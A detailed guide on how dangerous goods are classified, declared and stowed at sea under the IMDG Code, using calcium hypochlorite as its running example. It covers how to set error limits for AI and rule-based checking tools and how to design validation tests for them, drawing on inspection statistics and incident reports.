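# Validating and Checking AI Advice on the Classification, Declaration and Stowage of Dangerous Goods

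## How hazardous cargo is classified, declared and stowed, and where software helps

Dangerous goods are substances and articles that transport rules list or define as hazardous, such as petrol, fireworks, pesticides, lithium batteries and swimming-pool chlorine. United States law calls them hazardous materials. At sea, much of this cargo travels in ordinary freight containers, stacked among containers of furniture and food. The world's container ports handled about 800 million twenty-foot units in 2022, and *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) puts the share containing some dangerous goods at about 8 per cent. That share is an internal estimate by NCB Hazcheck, which sells software for checking such cargo and employs all but one of the paper's authors, so it is only a rough guide.

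The International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code, or IMDG Code, governs the carriage of dangerous goods at sea. It began in 1965 as a recommendation and became mandatory on 1 January 2004 under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea (Maternová and Materna, 2022, *Human as a Main Risk Driver*). According to a British government notice, *MIN 715 (M) Carriage of cargoes*, the Code covers classification, notification, packaging, labelling, stowage (where on the ship the goods may go) and segregation (which goods must stay apart). It runs to hundreds of pages and changes every two years. The edition now in force incorporates Amendment 42-24.

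Calcium hypochlorite, a white or yellowish solid that disinfects swimming pools and drinking water, is a useful example. In a hot container it can break down on its own, giving off heat, chlorine and oxygen. UK P&I Club's *Calcium Hypochlorite* (2023), a chapter of cargo advice from a mutual insurer of shipowners, attributes numerous fires and explosions to it.

### From powder to UN number

The consignor, usually called the "shipper" in the trade, is the party that offers the goods for transport and starts by identifying the product's hazards. The Code sorts hazards into nine classes. *Export Packaging for Safe Transportation of Dangerous Goods by Air & Sea* (2026), from India's maritime regulator, the Directorate General of Shipping, lists them in order: explosives, gases, flammable liquids, flammable solids, oxidizing substances and organic peroxides, toxic and infectious substances, radioactive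 material, corrosives, and a ninth class for hazards that fit nowhere else, including lithium batteries. Calcium hypochlorite falls in class 5.1, oxidizing substances, because it gives off oxygen as it decomposes, and oxygen feeds fire. A product with a second hazard keeps its main class and is also assigned a subsidiary hazard.

The packing group then grades the danger, from I (worst) to III. If nobody has classified a solid oxidizer before, a laboratory grades it with a burning test. The laboratory mixes the powder with cellulose, lights the mixture, and compares its burning time with those of reference mixtures. Ordinary dry calcium hypochlorite doesn't need this test because the Code already lists it by name in packing group II, according to the database of Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing (BAM).

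Calcium hypochlorite has several four-digit UN numbers. The right one depends on the product's available chlorine (a measure of bleaching strength), its water content and whether it is also corrosive. The table pairs the common entries with the corrosive ones listed by Burgoynes (2015), a firm of forensic investigators.

| Product | UN number | UN number if also corrosive |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, more than 39% available chlorine | 1748 | 3485 |
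| Dry mixture, more than 10% and up to 39% available chlorine | 2208 | 3486 |
| Hydrated, 5.5% to 16% water | 2880 | 3487 |

So two people can agree that a chemical is calcium hypochlorite and still disagree on its UN number. The name on the drum doesn't settle the question, because UK P&I Club lists about twenty names for the substance, including HTH, CCH, Lo-Bax and chloride of lime, and most of them don't indicate water content or corrosivity.

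The UN number comes with a proper shipping name, the official transport name, which here is CALCIUM HYPOCHLORITE, DRY. This can differ from the chemical name. In BAM's data, for example, mercury(I) bromide travels as MERCURY BROMIDES, UN 1634. Many products have no entry of their own and go under a generic name ending in N.O.S. ("not otherwise specified"), with the chemical in brackets. BAM's *UN 3262 Calcium hydroxide, solid IMDG-Code, Amdt. 42-24 (Shortinfo)* uses the name CORROSIVE SOLID, BASIC, INORGANIC, N.O.S. (Calcium hydroxide). Generic entries call for more judgement than named ones, because the consignor has to pick the entry that fits the hazards and has no row to check that choice against.

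Consignors commonly take the facts from the safety data sheet, a sixteen-section document from the chemical's supplier. Section 9 covers physical and chemical properties, section 10 covers stability and reactivity, and section 14 gives the UN number, proper shipping name, class and packing group for transport. Suppliers write the sheet mainly for people who handle the chemical at work, and section 14 may follow an older amendment of the IMDG Code or the rules for another mode of transport. A consignor who copies the sheet, or pastes it into a chatbot, is still responsible for the result. Finnlines' *IMDG Code Amendment 42-24*, a carrier's notice to its customers, makes shippers responsible for classifying and declaring goods under the current rules.

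### Reading the Dangerous Goods List

The UN number and proper shipping name lead to a row in the Dangerous Goods List, the Code's central table, which has over 3,000 entries and 18 columns. Part of the row for dry calcium hypochlorite appears below, with stowage details from the UK P&I Club that date from the preceding amendment, 41-22.

| Column | What it holds | Dry calcium hypochlorite |
|---|---|---|
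| 1 | UN number | 1748 |
| 2 | Proper shipping name | CALCIUM HYPOCHLORITE, DRY |
| 3 | Class | 5.1 |
| 5 | Packing group | II |
| 6 | Special provisions | 314 |
| 16a | Stowage | Category D, codes SW1 and SW11 |
| 16b | Segregation | Codes meaning "separated from" acids, ammonium compounds, cyanides and peroxides |

Other columns list subsidiary hazards and the marine pollutant mark (4), the limits under which small packages are partially exempt (7), packing instructions (8), tank instructions (13) and codes for responding to fires and spills (15).

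Much of the row consists of references to other parts of the Code, so anyone who reads only the row will eventually get the answer wrong. The "314" in column 6 refers to a passage that requires shade from direct sunlight, distance from every source of heat, and adequate ventilation. Another chapter defines SW1 and SW11.

Segregation takes the most steps to check. To apply "Separated from acids", one has to know which other cargoes count as acids, and their class is not enough to tell, since strong acids and strong alkalis are both in class 8. The Code therefore sorts goods with similar chemistry into 18 segregation groups, including acids, cyanides and hypochlorites, and lists the members separately. Goods under an N.O.S. name do not appear in those lists. According to BAM's *General segregation provisions*, an undated copy of the relevant chapter, the consignor of such a product has to decide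 whether it belongs in a group and, if so, write that in the transport document. If the consignor of an acidic mixture forgets to do this, a checker can read the correct row for calcium hypochlorite without error and still pass a container that holds both.

Further rules can tighten or relax the segregation requirements. Where the general segregation table and column 16b conflict, column 16b takes precedence. If goods have a single subsidiary hazard, its segregation rules apply when they are stricter than those of the main class. For goods with more than one subsidiary hazard, column 16b gives the instruction directly. For example, bromine chloride, a toxic gas that is also oxidizing and corrosive, follows the rules for class 5.1 but must be "separated from" class 7. Other provisions relax the requirements, so a checker that used only the classes would sometimes require unnecessary segregation.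 Trichlorosilane, silicon tetrachloride and dichlorosilane belong to three different classes but need no segregation from one another, because scientific evidence shows that they do not react dangerously together.

Rows also change between editions of the IMDG Code. Hazcheck's *A42 IMDG Code detailed summary for download* (2024) records that UN 3129 and UN 3130, two generic entries for water-reactive liquids, moved to stowage category D (on deck only) in packing groups II and III. An answer learned from the previous edition may now be wrong.

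Road, rail, air and sea rules are all based on the United Nations Model Regulations. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, describes the IMDG Code as those regulations plus requirements particular to the sea, such as stowage. Dry calcium hypochlorite has the same UN number, class and packing group in every mode that BAM compares, although the air rules attach a different special provision, A136. The United States has its own table of hazardous materials in federal regulations, but for shipments by water it assigns substances to segregation groups largely according to the IMDG Code, as the text at FindLaw shows. Quantity limits can differ between packing groups of the same UN number. For hydrated calcium hypochlorite, UN 2880, HazMat Tool's *substance information*, an unofficial copy of the American table, gives a passenger-aircraft limit of 5 kg in packing group II and 25 kg in packing group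 III.

### Declaration and packing

Everyone after the consignor in the transport chain depends on the declaration. It gives the UN number, proper shipping name, class and any subsidiary hazard, packing group, number and kind of packages, and quantity. The consignor also signs and dates a statement that the details are complete and comply with the rules. Maternová and Materna describe the shipper as the first source of information in the chain and say that the shipper's document then goes to every other party.

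A freight forwarder often books space with the carrier on the consignor's behalf and passes on the cargo data, sometimes by retyping it. Maternová and Materna give the example of an agent who misreads the UN number on the document. Some forwarders also consolidate cargo, combining small lots from several shippers in one container. This creates a segregation problem that no single shipper could have noticed, such as when one customer sends pool chlorine and another sends an acid. Under IIMS's *Guidance on packing dangerous goods for carriage by sea* (2018), an industry guide, the shipper checks segregation before booking and the packer checks it again before packing. The guide covers the packer's responsibility for consolidated cargo separately.

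The packer works under the Code's requirements and insurers' recommendations, which go further. The Code requires packagings of a tested and approved design. Goods that must be segregated from each other cannot share a container, apart from narrow exceptions. When the only dangerous goods in a container are more than 4,000 kg of packaged goods under one UN number, the Code also requires that number on the outside, in digits at least 65 mm high. For calcium hypochlorite, the International Group of P&I Clubs recommends packages of at most 45 kg and, where the cargo may start to decompose at about 40°C, no more than 14 tonnes per container. A tool that reports the 14-tonne limit as a rule of the Code is wrong, though the mistake is harmless.

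The UK P&I Club also advises using drums, so that air can move between them and carry heat away. The packer then signs a packing certificate and closes the doors. After that, almost nobody sees the cargo, and the terminal, the carrier and the crew work from the documents.

### Stowage and segregation on board

The carrier decides whether to accept the booking, and its ship planner assigns each container a slot. The terminal needs notice of dangerous goods before they arrive, stores them in its yard and loads them according to the plan. The ship's officers receive the plan and the dangerous goods manifest, which lists the dangerous goods on board and where they are stowed.

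Compliance Training Online's *Stowage Provisions* quotes the Code's definition of stowage as "the proper placement of dangerous goods on board a ship". Each entry in the Code has a stowage category, 01 to 05 for explosives and A to E for the other classes. Calcium hypochlorite is in category D, which allows stowage only on deck on cargo ships and prohibits the goods on ships with more than a small number of passengers. Heat is the reason for keeping it out of the hold. UK P&I Club reports that containers of UN 2880 in large drums of about 200 kg each can begin to decompose at temperatures as low as 30°C, and a hold next to heated fuel tanks gets that warm. The stowage codes also rule out many places on deck. SW11, for example, requires shade from the sun.

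Segregation on board means distance between incompatible goods, steel decks or bulkheads between them, or some combination. The Code has four terms for it:

- "away from"
- "separated from"
- "separated by a complete compartment or hold from"
- "separated longitudinally by an intervening complete compartment or hold from"

The distance each segregation term requires, in metres or container spaces, depends on the type of ship. Unlike stowage, segregation depends on what is in the other containers and where they are, so any late booking or restow can make it incorrect.

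### How an early error travels

Uffe Ernst-Frederiksen of Maersk Line wrote in the foreword to IIMS's *Guidance on packing dangerous goods for carriage by sea* (2019) that "Dangerous Goods problems at sea start on land". For example, if a consignor describes calcium hypochlorite as a non-hazardous cleaning product, the forwarder books it as general cargo and a consolidator may load it beside textiles. The planner doesn't know that stowage category D applies and puts the container wherever its weight suits. The crew don't know that a fire there would release chlorine. Everyone after the consignor may have done their job properly with the information they had.

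Something similar happened on the *KMTC Hong Kong* in May 2019, in the port of Laem Chabang, Thailand. Misdeclared containers of calcium hypochlorite, stowed low in the stacks contrary to the Code, exploded and burned. UK P&I Club reports that the toxic smoke put 37 people in hospital; Maternová and Materna put the figure at 130 and report that there were 13 containers of the chemical. On the *Interasia Tenacity*, undeclared batteries were missing from the manifest, the special list and the stowage plan, so the crew did not know about them, according to the Directorate General of Shipping.

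Smaller errors are harder to spot. UK P&I Club warns that some calcium hypochlorite from China is shipped under UN 2465, the number of a different chlorine compound. The fields in such a declaration can all be consistent, so comparing them will not reveal the error. Carriers have few other ways to discover it. Maternová and Materna list random inspections by the carrier, random inspections by port authorities, and incidents.

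### Four kinds of software

Each kind of tool is used at a different point in this chain and needs different information. Anyone approving a tool should first find out which kind it is, since vendors may well sell any of them as "AI".

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | How established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | Structured data: UN number, class, packing group, packages, other goods in the unit | Pass or fail, with the rule that the data break | Long established |
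| Language model | A question in ordinary language, sometimes with documents | An answer in prose | New |
| Screening tool | Booking text and data about the shipment | A list of suspicious bookings for staff to check | Keyword search is old, machine learning newer |
| Stowage planner | Containers, their dangerous goods data, the ship's layout and route | A slot for each container | Long established, and still a research subject |

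A rule engine applies the Code as fixed, hand-written logic. It will always reject UN 1748 declared as class 8 instead of 5.1, or calcium hypochlorite in the same container as a declared acid. Thomas and colleagues call this the dominant approach in commercial practice. They have a stake in the matter, but their list of its weaknesses is fair: people must write the rules by hand and revise them with each amendment, and the software can answer only the structured queries its designers foresaw. Researchers have also encoded the Code's provisions as a formal network of substances and logical rules, from which a program can infer the segregation between two goods, but this network also has to be revised by hand.

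Language models, AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text, can answer everyday questions that a rule engine cannot. Someone can ask whether pool chlorine may go below deck near drain cleaner, without giving a UN number, and get a readable reply. But "pool chlorine" might be any of the entries in the first table or another compound, and a model can answer without asking which. Thomas and colleagues add that models give confident answers whether or not they have the information, and that two wordings of the same question can produce different answers. Web search or a supplied copy of the rules helps, but the model may still misread the text. People in the industry use these systems anyway. NCB Hazcheck reports a growing number of requests to verify AI-written answers, although it gives no count.

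The two can also work in series. A language model might read a safety data sheet, fill in the UN number and packing group, and pass them to a rule engine. The engine's result then looks as reliable as ever, but it depends on fields that the model extracted, so tests of such a product have to cover the extraction too.

Screening tools instead look for bookings whose descriptions may be false. The simplest ones search for keywords, which for calcium hypochlorite would have to include HTH, CCH and its other trade names. Newer ones look for patterns across shippers, routes and descriptions. These tools only flag suspicious bookings, so someone still has to ask for documents or open the container. A plausible description can easily get past a keyword search. On the *Eugen Maersk* in June 2013, a fire spread from one container to others nearby, and the papers for all of them listed household goods.

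Stowage planning software has to place thousands of containers while keeping the ship stable, not burying containers that must come off at the next port, and following the dangerous goods rules. In the research models that Thomas and colleagues cite, segregation is a constraint on the search, so the program discards any plan that puts incompatible containers too close together. Stowage categories are simpler to apply. For a container in category D, the program removes every slot below deck before the search starts. If the same chemical is declared as household goods, its container has no category, and the program may put it anywhere in the hold.

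## What error rates the rules allow and what inspections find

No main transport regime sets a permitted rate of wrong classification or wrong segregation. At sea, chapter VII of SOLAS requires packaged dangerous goods to comply with the IMDG Code. Annex 18 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, makes the air shipper responsible for correctly classifying, packing, marking, labelling and documenting a package before offering it for transport. ADR, the European agreement on dangerous goods by road, and its rail counterpart RID require consignors to hand over only consignments that conform to the rules. United States regulations forbid anyone to offer or accept a hazardous material for transport unless its classification, description, packaging, marking and labelling are all correct.

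The duty applies to each shipment. If a tool classifies 99 shipments correctly and nobody catches its mistake on the hundredth, the operator has one unlawful shipment, which the 99 correct ones don't offset. A UN number is either right or wrong, so it can't have a numerical tolerance like those published for ships' loading computers, which calculate stability. Those tolerances exist because a calculated draught can be slightly off and still be usable.

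Governments enforce this duty by inspecting a sample and penalising the breaches they find. According to the US Coast Guard's *National Container Inspection Program Manual* (2019), inspecting every container that enters or leaves the country is neither necessary nor possible. Coast Guard inspectors choose containers by risk and can detain a container or issue a notice of violation. Most breaches will go undetected, but they are still unlawful.

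Civil penalties under the federal hazardous materials statute apply to people who break the rules "knowingly", which includes what a reasonable person using reasonable care would have known. An honest mistake may therefore go unpunished, but the defence depends on the care taken rather than on a low average error rate. A record of having tested the tool would probably help.

### Reliefs for small quantities

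The Code does relax its requirements for some small packages. These reliefs are limits on quantity, and goods that meet the conditions comply fully.

Limited quantities are the most common case. Column 7 of the Dangerous Goods List gives the largest amount allowed in each inner container, and the whole package may normally weigh no more than 30 kg. Such goods are exempt from most of the stowage and segregation requirements that apply to larger amounts. The National Cargo Bureau is an American non-profit inspection body that owns NCB Hazcheck. Its white paper *A comprehensive holistic approach to enhance safety* (2022) lists flammable liquids wrongly declared as limited quantities as a common form of misdeclaration, which can put the liquids next to incompatible goods or a source of ignition. Excepted quantities are smaller still, at most 30 g or 30 ml in each inner container, and a freight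 container may hold no more than 1,000 such packages.

Special Provision 188 separately relaxes the rules for small lithium batteries, with no limit on the quantity per container. PortNews' *Global liner group urges IMO to set lithium battery declaration threshold* gives the example of a container with about 4,200 laptops, which can travel without dangerous goods documents or placards. The laptops' batteries hold about 416 kWh in total, as much as those of three or four electric cars. That is about 99 watt-hours per laptop, just under the provision's limit of 100 for a lithium-ion battery. The World Shipping Council, the trade association of the container lines, and five governments have asked the IMO to set a threshold above which shippers would have to declare the load. The proposal was due before an IMO sub-committee in September 2026.

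Anyone marking a tool's answers has to take these reliefs into account. Under the present text, a tool that classes the laptop container as exempt is right, even though a ship's master would surely want to know about it. If the IMO adopts a threshold, the same answer will become wrong. Wrongly granting a relief, which may put flammable liquid in an unsafe place, is more serious than wrongly refusing one, which causes extra work.

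### Why the IMO's risk criteria don't give an error rate

People looking for an official number sometimes turn to formal safety assessment, the IMO's method for deciding whether a proposed safety rule is worth its cost. Analysts identify the hazards, estimate the risk from each, list measures that would reduce it, compare costs with benefits, and make a recommendation. The IMO's guidelines include indicative limits on individual risk. A crew member's chance of being killed in an accident on board should not exceed 1 in 1,000 per year, and the limit for passengers and people ashore is 1 in 10,000. Analysts treat a risk below 1 in a million as negligible. Between that level and the limits, operators should reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

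These are deaths per person per year from all accidents on the ship, whereas a tool's error rate is wrong answers per question. Converting one into the other takes four more numbers:

- how many questions the tool answers in a year
- what share of its wrong answers get past the human check
- how often a wrongly accepted container burns, leaks or explodes
- how many people die when one does

An operator can measure the first two. The third would have to come from industry-wide data by type of cargo, and no such figures appear to have been published. It is therefore a mistake for a specification to allow one wrong answer in 1,000 "in line with IMO risk criteria", because an error rate is not the same quantity as a level of risk.

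### What port-state inspections find

An IMO circular encourages governments to inspect containers in their ports and report the results. The IMO stopped publishing the combined figures in 2024, and the World Shipping Council took over. Its submission covering 2025 is *Consolidated Results of Container Inspection Programmes*. *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies* (Schuler, 2026) reports that seven governments inspected 93,079 units in 2025 and found deficiencies in 9,645, a rate of 10.36 per cent. The earlier rates below come from the World Shipping Council.

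| Year | Deficiency rate | Change from the year before, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.36% | down 1.03 |
| 2024 | 11.39% | up 0.39 |
| 2023 | 11.00% | up 3.16 |
| 2022 | 7.84% | down 3.02 |
| 2021 | 10.86% | up 3.45 |
| 2020 | 7.41% | up 0.87 |
| 2019 | 6.54% | down 1.86 |
| 2018 | 8.40% | down 0.24 |
| 2017 | 8.64% | not shown |

The rate has passed 10 per cent in four of the last five years (Schuler's article counts three). The list of reporting countries changed between 2024 and 2025, so the fall in 2025 may not show progress. Canada dropped out and Sweden joined, and national rates differ so much that such a change could move the total by itself. In 2024 they ranged from under 2 per cent in Chile to 55 per cent in the Netherlands, according to *IMO container inspections leave room for improvement*, an article by TT Club, which insures transport companies. The article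 suggests that the spread may come as much from how each country selects and inspects containers as from how well shippers comply.

Most deficiencies have nothing to do with classification. ICHCA's *WSC report reveals 11.39% deficiency rate found by government cargo inspection programmes*, a notice from the cargo handlers' association, breaks down the 77,688 inspections of 2024:

| Deficiency | Units | Share of all inspected units |
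|---|---|---|
| Placarding and marking | 4,373 | 5.6% |
| Stowage and securing inside the unit | 4,125 | 5.3% |
| Documentation | 913 | 1.2% |
| Packaging | 804 | 1.0% |
| Structure of the container | 63 | 0.1% |

The counts add up to more than the roughly 8,850 deficient units because some units had several faults. Only the documentation row relates closely to what a classification tool does, and it mixes wrong UN numbers with paperwork faults that endanger nobody. A vendor who compares a tool's 3 per cent error rate with the 11.39 per cent is comparing it mainly with missing placards and loose cargo.

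The 91 per cent rate of placarding faults reported for South Korea must be a share of the units found deficient. TT Club gives it as a share of all units inspected, but the highest overall deficiency rate of any country was 55 per cent.

### How inspectors choose containers

In the United States, inspection results can depend heavily on how containers are selected. The US Coast Guard manual requires units to inspect equal numbers of hazardous and general cargo containers, except at ports where this would hold up trade. If only about 8 per cent of containers hold dangerous goods, as NCB Hazcheck estimates, their share of inspections is about six times their share of all containers. Up to a tenth of the inspected containers may be empty, which lowers the rate of deficiencies found.

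Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 per cent of hazardous containers and 2 per cent of other containers are deficient. Inspecting equal numbers of each would give a deficiency rate of 11 per cent. Weighting the two rates by each type's share of actual traffic would give 3.4 per cent, with no difference in how shippers behave.

The manual claims too much when it says that a port zone that meets its inspection goal can be 95 per cent certain of having inspected a representative cross-section. A sample-size formula gives that kind of assurance only when inspectors choose containers at random, and the manual directs them towards the riskiest ones.

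Targeted inspections can find a much higher deficiency rate. In April 2025 the US Coast Guard used customs screening data to choose three warehouses around New York for spot checks. The Coast Guard's *Coast Guard, partners ramp up efforts targeting containers* (2025) reports a 60 per cent deficiency rate for hazardous materials.

The published rates may also be too low. TT Club notes that the reporting countries are well regulated and mostly inspected exports, and it expects the worldwide rate to be far higher. A normal Coast Guard inspection goes no further than the first three feet of cargo inside the doors, or the first tier of packing timber if that is nearer, and staffing plans allow 30 minutes for it. Inspectors would usually miss a drum of undeclared pool chlorine at the far end. Because the series is biased in both directions, it can't give a failure rate for world trade, and Schuler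 warns against using it as one.

### The National Cargo Bureau's 500 inspections

In March 2018 a fire on the *Maersk Honam* in the Arabian Sea killed five of her crew. Investigators never determined the cause, but the industry suspected undeclared or misdeclared goods. Maersk asked the National Cargo Bureau to inspect 100 inbound containers. The Bureau widened the exercise to 500 free inspections for carriers on the board of CINS, a network for sharing reports of cargo incidents. The aim was to open containers that nobody normally inspects. The Bureau's *Container Inspection Safety Initiative* gives the results.

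| Group | Inspected | Failed | Failure rate | Document or declaration fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goods, imports | 158 | 109 | 69% | 12 |
| Dangerous goods, exports | 105 | 40 | 38% | 5 |
| Other cargo, imports | 187 | 96 | 51% | not applicable |
| Other cargo, exports | 50 | 29 | 58% | not applicable |
| All | 500 | 274 | 55% | 17 |

The import row is easy to misquote because the number 69 appears twice in the original. Of the 158 dangerous goods imports, 69 per cent failed for any reason, and 69 containers, or 44 per cent, failed on securing. The Bureau has also been imprecise with its own figures. Its 2023 notice, *NCB Container Inspection Safety Initiative*, says that 43 per cent of containers failed because of poorly secured dangerous goods, but that percentage is of all 500 containers, nearly half of which held no declared dangerous goods.

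The declaration figures need the most care because they look closest to what a tool does. The white paper reports that about 6.5 per cent of the dangerous goods containers held misdeclared goods. That matches 17 out of 263, where 17 is the total in a column headed "Failed Docs/Misdeclared", so the figure seems to include containers whose only fault was in their papers. Inspectors will also have missed some misdeclarations, since opening the doors doesn't expose calcium hypochlorite that is labelled and declared as UN 2465.

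The white paper adds that 2.5 per cent of the dangerous goods imports, or about four of the 158 containers, held misdeclared cargo that posed a serious risk. It applies this percentage to 5.4 million dangerous goods containers a year, which gives an estimate of 135,000 seriously misdeclared containers. This estimate is weakly supported because the sample was small and wasn't random. Even a random sample of that size would leave a plausible range of about 1 to 6 per cent for the true rate.

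For exports, the Bureau's results can be compared with those of its routine inspections in the United States, where 7.9 per cent of 32,387 dangerous goods containers failed in one year. Among exporters new to inspection, the figure was 38 per cent. The Bureau thinks shippers take more care when they expect an inspection. That is plausible, though its inspectors may also have looked harder during a special exercise. Either way, the failure rate for one country's dangerous goods differed almost fivefold depending on which containers were inspected, so there is no single human error rate.

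The National Cargo Bureau also reviewed dangerous goods on board container ships 3,286 times over three years. It found a stowage or segregation error in 24 per cent of the reviews and discrepancies in the manifest, such as missing stowage positions or wrong UN numbers, in 71 per cent. These percentages are per ship, and a ship may carry hundreds of dangerous goods containers. If each ship carried 200 and errors were independent, an error rate of 0.14 per cent per container would be enough to produce at least one error on 24 per cent of ships. Anyone testing a stowage tool container by container should compare its error rate with a figure near 0.14 per cent, if they make such a comparison at all.

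The Bureau sells inspections and owns a software company, and its white paper recommends both inspections and software, so it is not a neutral party. Still, it has published its counts, which most of the industry has not done, and it also warns that some carriers rely too heavily on programs that are out of date or that omit particular stowage provisions.

A second round began in 2023, with both remote and on-site inspections. IIMS lists Hapag-Lloyd, Maersk and MSC among the participants and says inspections had started. The Bureau does not appear to have published any results as of October 2026.

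### From faults to fires

Accidents are far rarer than faults. Container ship fires from all causes now occur about every 17 days, or about 21 times a year, according to Allianz figures reported in *Containership Fire Breaks Out Every 17 Days* (Schuler, 2026). The white paper quotes an older TT Club estimate of one major fire every 60 days, which isn't directly comparable because it excludes smaller fires. For scale, the World Shipping Council (2026) estimates that ships carried about 280 million containers in 2025.

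| What someone counted | Result | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Any deficiency, port states, 2025 | 10.36% | inspected unit |
| Documentation deficiency, port states, 2024 | 1.2% | inspected unit |
| Document or declaration fault, National Cargo Bureau | 6.5% | inspected dangerous goods container |
| Serious misdeclaration, National Cargo Bureau | 2.5% | inspected dangerous goods import |
| Stowage or segregation error, National Cargo Bureau | 24% | shipboard review |
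| Fires on container ships | about 21 a year | world fleet |

Two of these rows together give a rough idea of how seldom a serious misdeclaration ends in a fire. Even if the Bureau's extrapolated 135,000 containers accounted for all 21 fires, only about 1 in 6,000 of them would have caught fire in a year. The inputs are weak and come from different years, but the order of magnitude is useful. At that rate, a carrier that let 50 such containers aboard each year could expect to wait more than a century for a fire.

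Because fires are rare, a clean accident record is almost no evidence that a tool works. A vendor who reports five years without an incident would probably have had the same record with a bad tool. The approver has to count errors directly, and a strict limit on them makes sense because a fire can be as bad as the one on the *Maersk Honam*.

### Comparing the tool with people

There is some merit in the argument that, because people already get a good share of shipments wrong, a tool that makes fewer mistakes must be an improvement. If a tool does worse than the present staff on the same cases, nobody should approve it. Some comparisons are closer than port inspections, such as how often airlines reject declarations and how well people do on DGEval, a test of questions about the Code.

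A tool isn't good enough just because it makes fewer mistakes than people do, since the law doesn't allow anyone the average shipper's error rate. The inspection figures also count only the errors that remained after shippers, forwarders and packers had done their work, while a test of a tool usually measures its raw answers. And while a tired clerk may misread a single UN number, a tool with a wrong rule for hydrated calcium hypochlorite will probably get that product wrong for every customer until someone notices.

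### A limit for critical errors and another for minor ones

The law permits no errors, so anyone who finds a critical error should stop the shipment, correct the error, and find out what else the same fault affected. But zero can't be the test requirement, because no finite test can prove that the error rate is zero. The approver also needs to set a ceiling for the critical error rate, and the test must show that the true rate is below it.

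The ceiling can come from the operator's own workload. Let *N* be the number of answers the tool gives in a year, *e* its critical error rate, and *c* the share of those errors that the human check catches. The number of critical errors that get through in a year is then

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

If the approver will accept at most *B* of these in an average year, the ceiling on the tool's critical error rate is

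*e* = *B* / (*N* × (1 − *c*)).

Every input in this example is an assumption. A carrier puts 20,000 dangerous goods bookings a year through the tool and sets *B* at one.

| Share of critical errors the human check catches | Ceiling on the tool's critical error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |
| 50% | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| 80% | 0.025% (1 in 4,000) |

An approver who hasn't measured *c* should set it to zero. *B* records how many errors might go undetected. It does not allow anyone to ship a dangerous container, and a named manager should have to sign for *B*.

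Under the formula, if the 1.2 per cent documentation rate from port state inspections were treated as a permitted error rate, the same carrier would get 240 wrong answers a year. If all of them were critical and the human check caught 80 per cent, 48 would still get through.

A low overall error rate can hide repeated errors on one substance. Suppose five of the 20,000 bookings are for hydrated calcium hypochlorite, a chemical with a long record of fires, and the tool gets all five wrong but makes no other errors. Its overall error rate is 0.025 per cent, which is within the highest limit in the table. The limit therefore also needs to rule out critical errors that recur for the same substance or the same rule, however rare the cargo.

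An operator can set a limit for minor errors by comparing the time spent sorting them out with the time the tool saves. If the tool saves three minutes per booking, or 1,000 hours a year, and each minor error takes half an hour to sort out, an error rate of 10 per cent means the tool saves no time overall. At 2 per cent, sorting out errors takes 200 of the 1,000 hours, which many operators would accept. An operator with tight cut-off times might not, since a needless query could make a container miss its ship.

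| | Critical errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Calcium hypochlorite allowed below deck, or in a container with an acid | Segregation required between two goods that the Code exempts from it |
| Basis of the limit | The legal duty, then *B*, *N* and *c* | Cost of delay |
| Limit in the example | At most 0.025%, and none that recurs | At most 2% |
| When one turns up in use | Stop the shipment, suspend the tool for similar cargo, retest | Record it and correct it in the next version |

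The approver has to classify errors as critical or minor before the test begins, because afterwards there will be pressure to call awkward ones minor. A workable rule is to assume that everyone further down the chain believes the answer, and ask whether the goods could then be accepted, packed or stowed wrongly. A missing signature on a declaration is minor because it only holds up the booking. A missing segregation group for an acidic mixture under an N.O.S. name is critical, although it also looks like a clerical slip, because the acid could end up beside pool chlorine. Calling a harmless product dangerous is usually minor, but giving a dangerous product the wrong entry is usually critical, even within the same class, because the stowage and segregation requirements may differ. If the experts can't agree, the error should count as critical.

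A case that the tool declines to answer and passes to a person belongs in neither column, because counting it as an error would give the vendor a reason to make the tool guess. The time the referral takes should still count against the hours saved.

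## Planning a validation test and knowing when to repeat it

The approver should write the test plan before anyone runs the tool, because people who have already seen the results will be tempted to drop awkward cases. The plan starts with what the tool may decide and for whom. A testable description would be "The tool reads a safety data sheet for packaged goods going by sea and proposes a UN number, proper shipping name, class, subsidiary hazards and packing group to a trained booking clerk. It gives no advice on segregation." A description such as "supports dangerous goods compliance" is too vague to test.

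The user matters as much as the task. A trained clerk may know that the UN number for calcium hypochlorite depends on its water content and ask for the missing figure. A small exporter using the same tool on a website may not, so approving the tool for the clerk doesn't cover the exporter. The classification society DNV (2026), which surveys and certifies ships, recommends modelling the whole system around an AI component, including people and other software, because testing the component alone can miss some failures. The test should therefore start with the data sheet and end with what the clerk sees on the screen.

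DNV also publishes a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, the practice covers how to develop requirements for a particular case and show compliance with them throughout the system's life. It doesn't cover the operator's management systems or work processes, so the operator has to test its own checking procedure separately.

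The plan must also name the edition of the Code, such as Amendment 42-24. "The current Code" is too vague, because in some years two editions are valid, so a question can have two right answers.

### Drawing the cases

Most test cases should be a random sample of the operator's recent traffic, since the tool's error rate in use depends on what customers ship. A carrier could number the past year's dangerous goods bookings, pick 300 with a random number generator, and collect the documents that came with each. Bad scans and trade names such as HTH should stay in, because removing them would make the test easier than the tool's real work.

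A random sample will contain few of the most dangerous goods, so the plan needs a second, deliberately chosen set. For the booking clerk's tool, this set might include all six calcium hypochlorite entries, acidic mixtures under N.O.S. names, and goods with two subsidiary hazards. Some cases should lack a necessary fact. For example, if a data sheet gives the available chlorine but not the water content, the tool should ask for the water content. The two sets need separate error rates, because a pooled rate would describe neither ordinary traffic nor the rare goods. Testing a screening tool also requires a random sample of the bookings it did not flag.

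### Settling the reference answers

Two dangerous goods experts should each work out the reference answers from the documents and the Code, without seeing the tool's output or each other's work. The original declarations can't serve as reference answers because some will be wrong. The experts then compare answers and settle each difference by finding the provision that decides it. If they still disagree, the tool should probably refer the case to a person, and that referral can be the reference answer.

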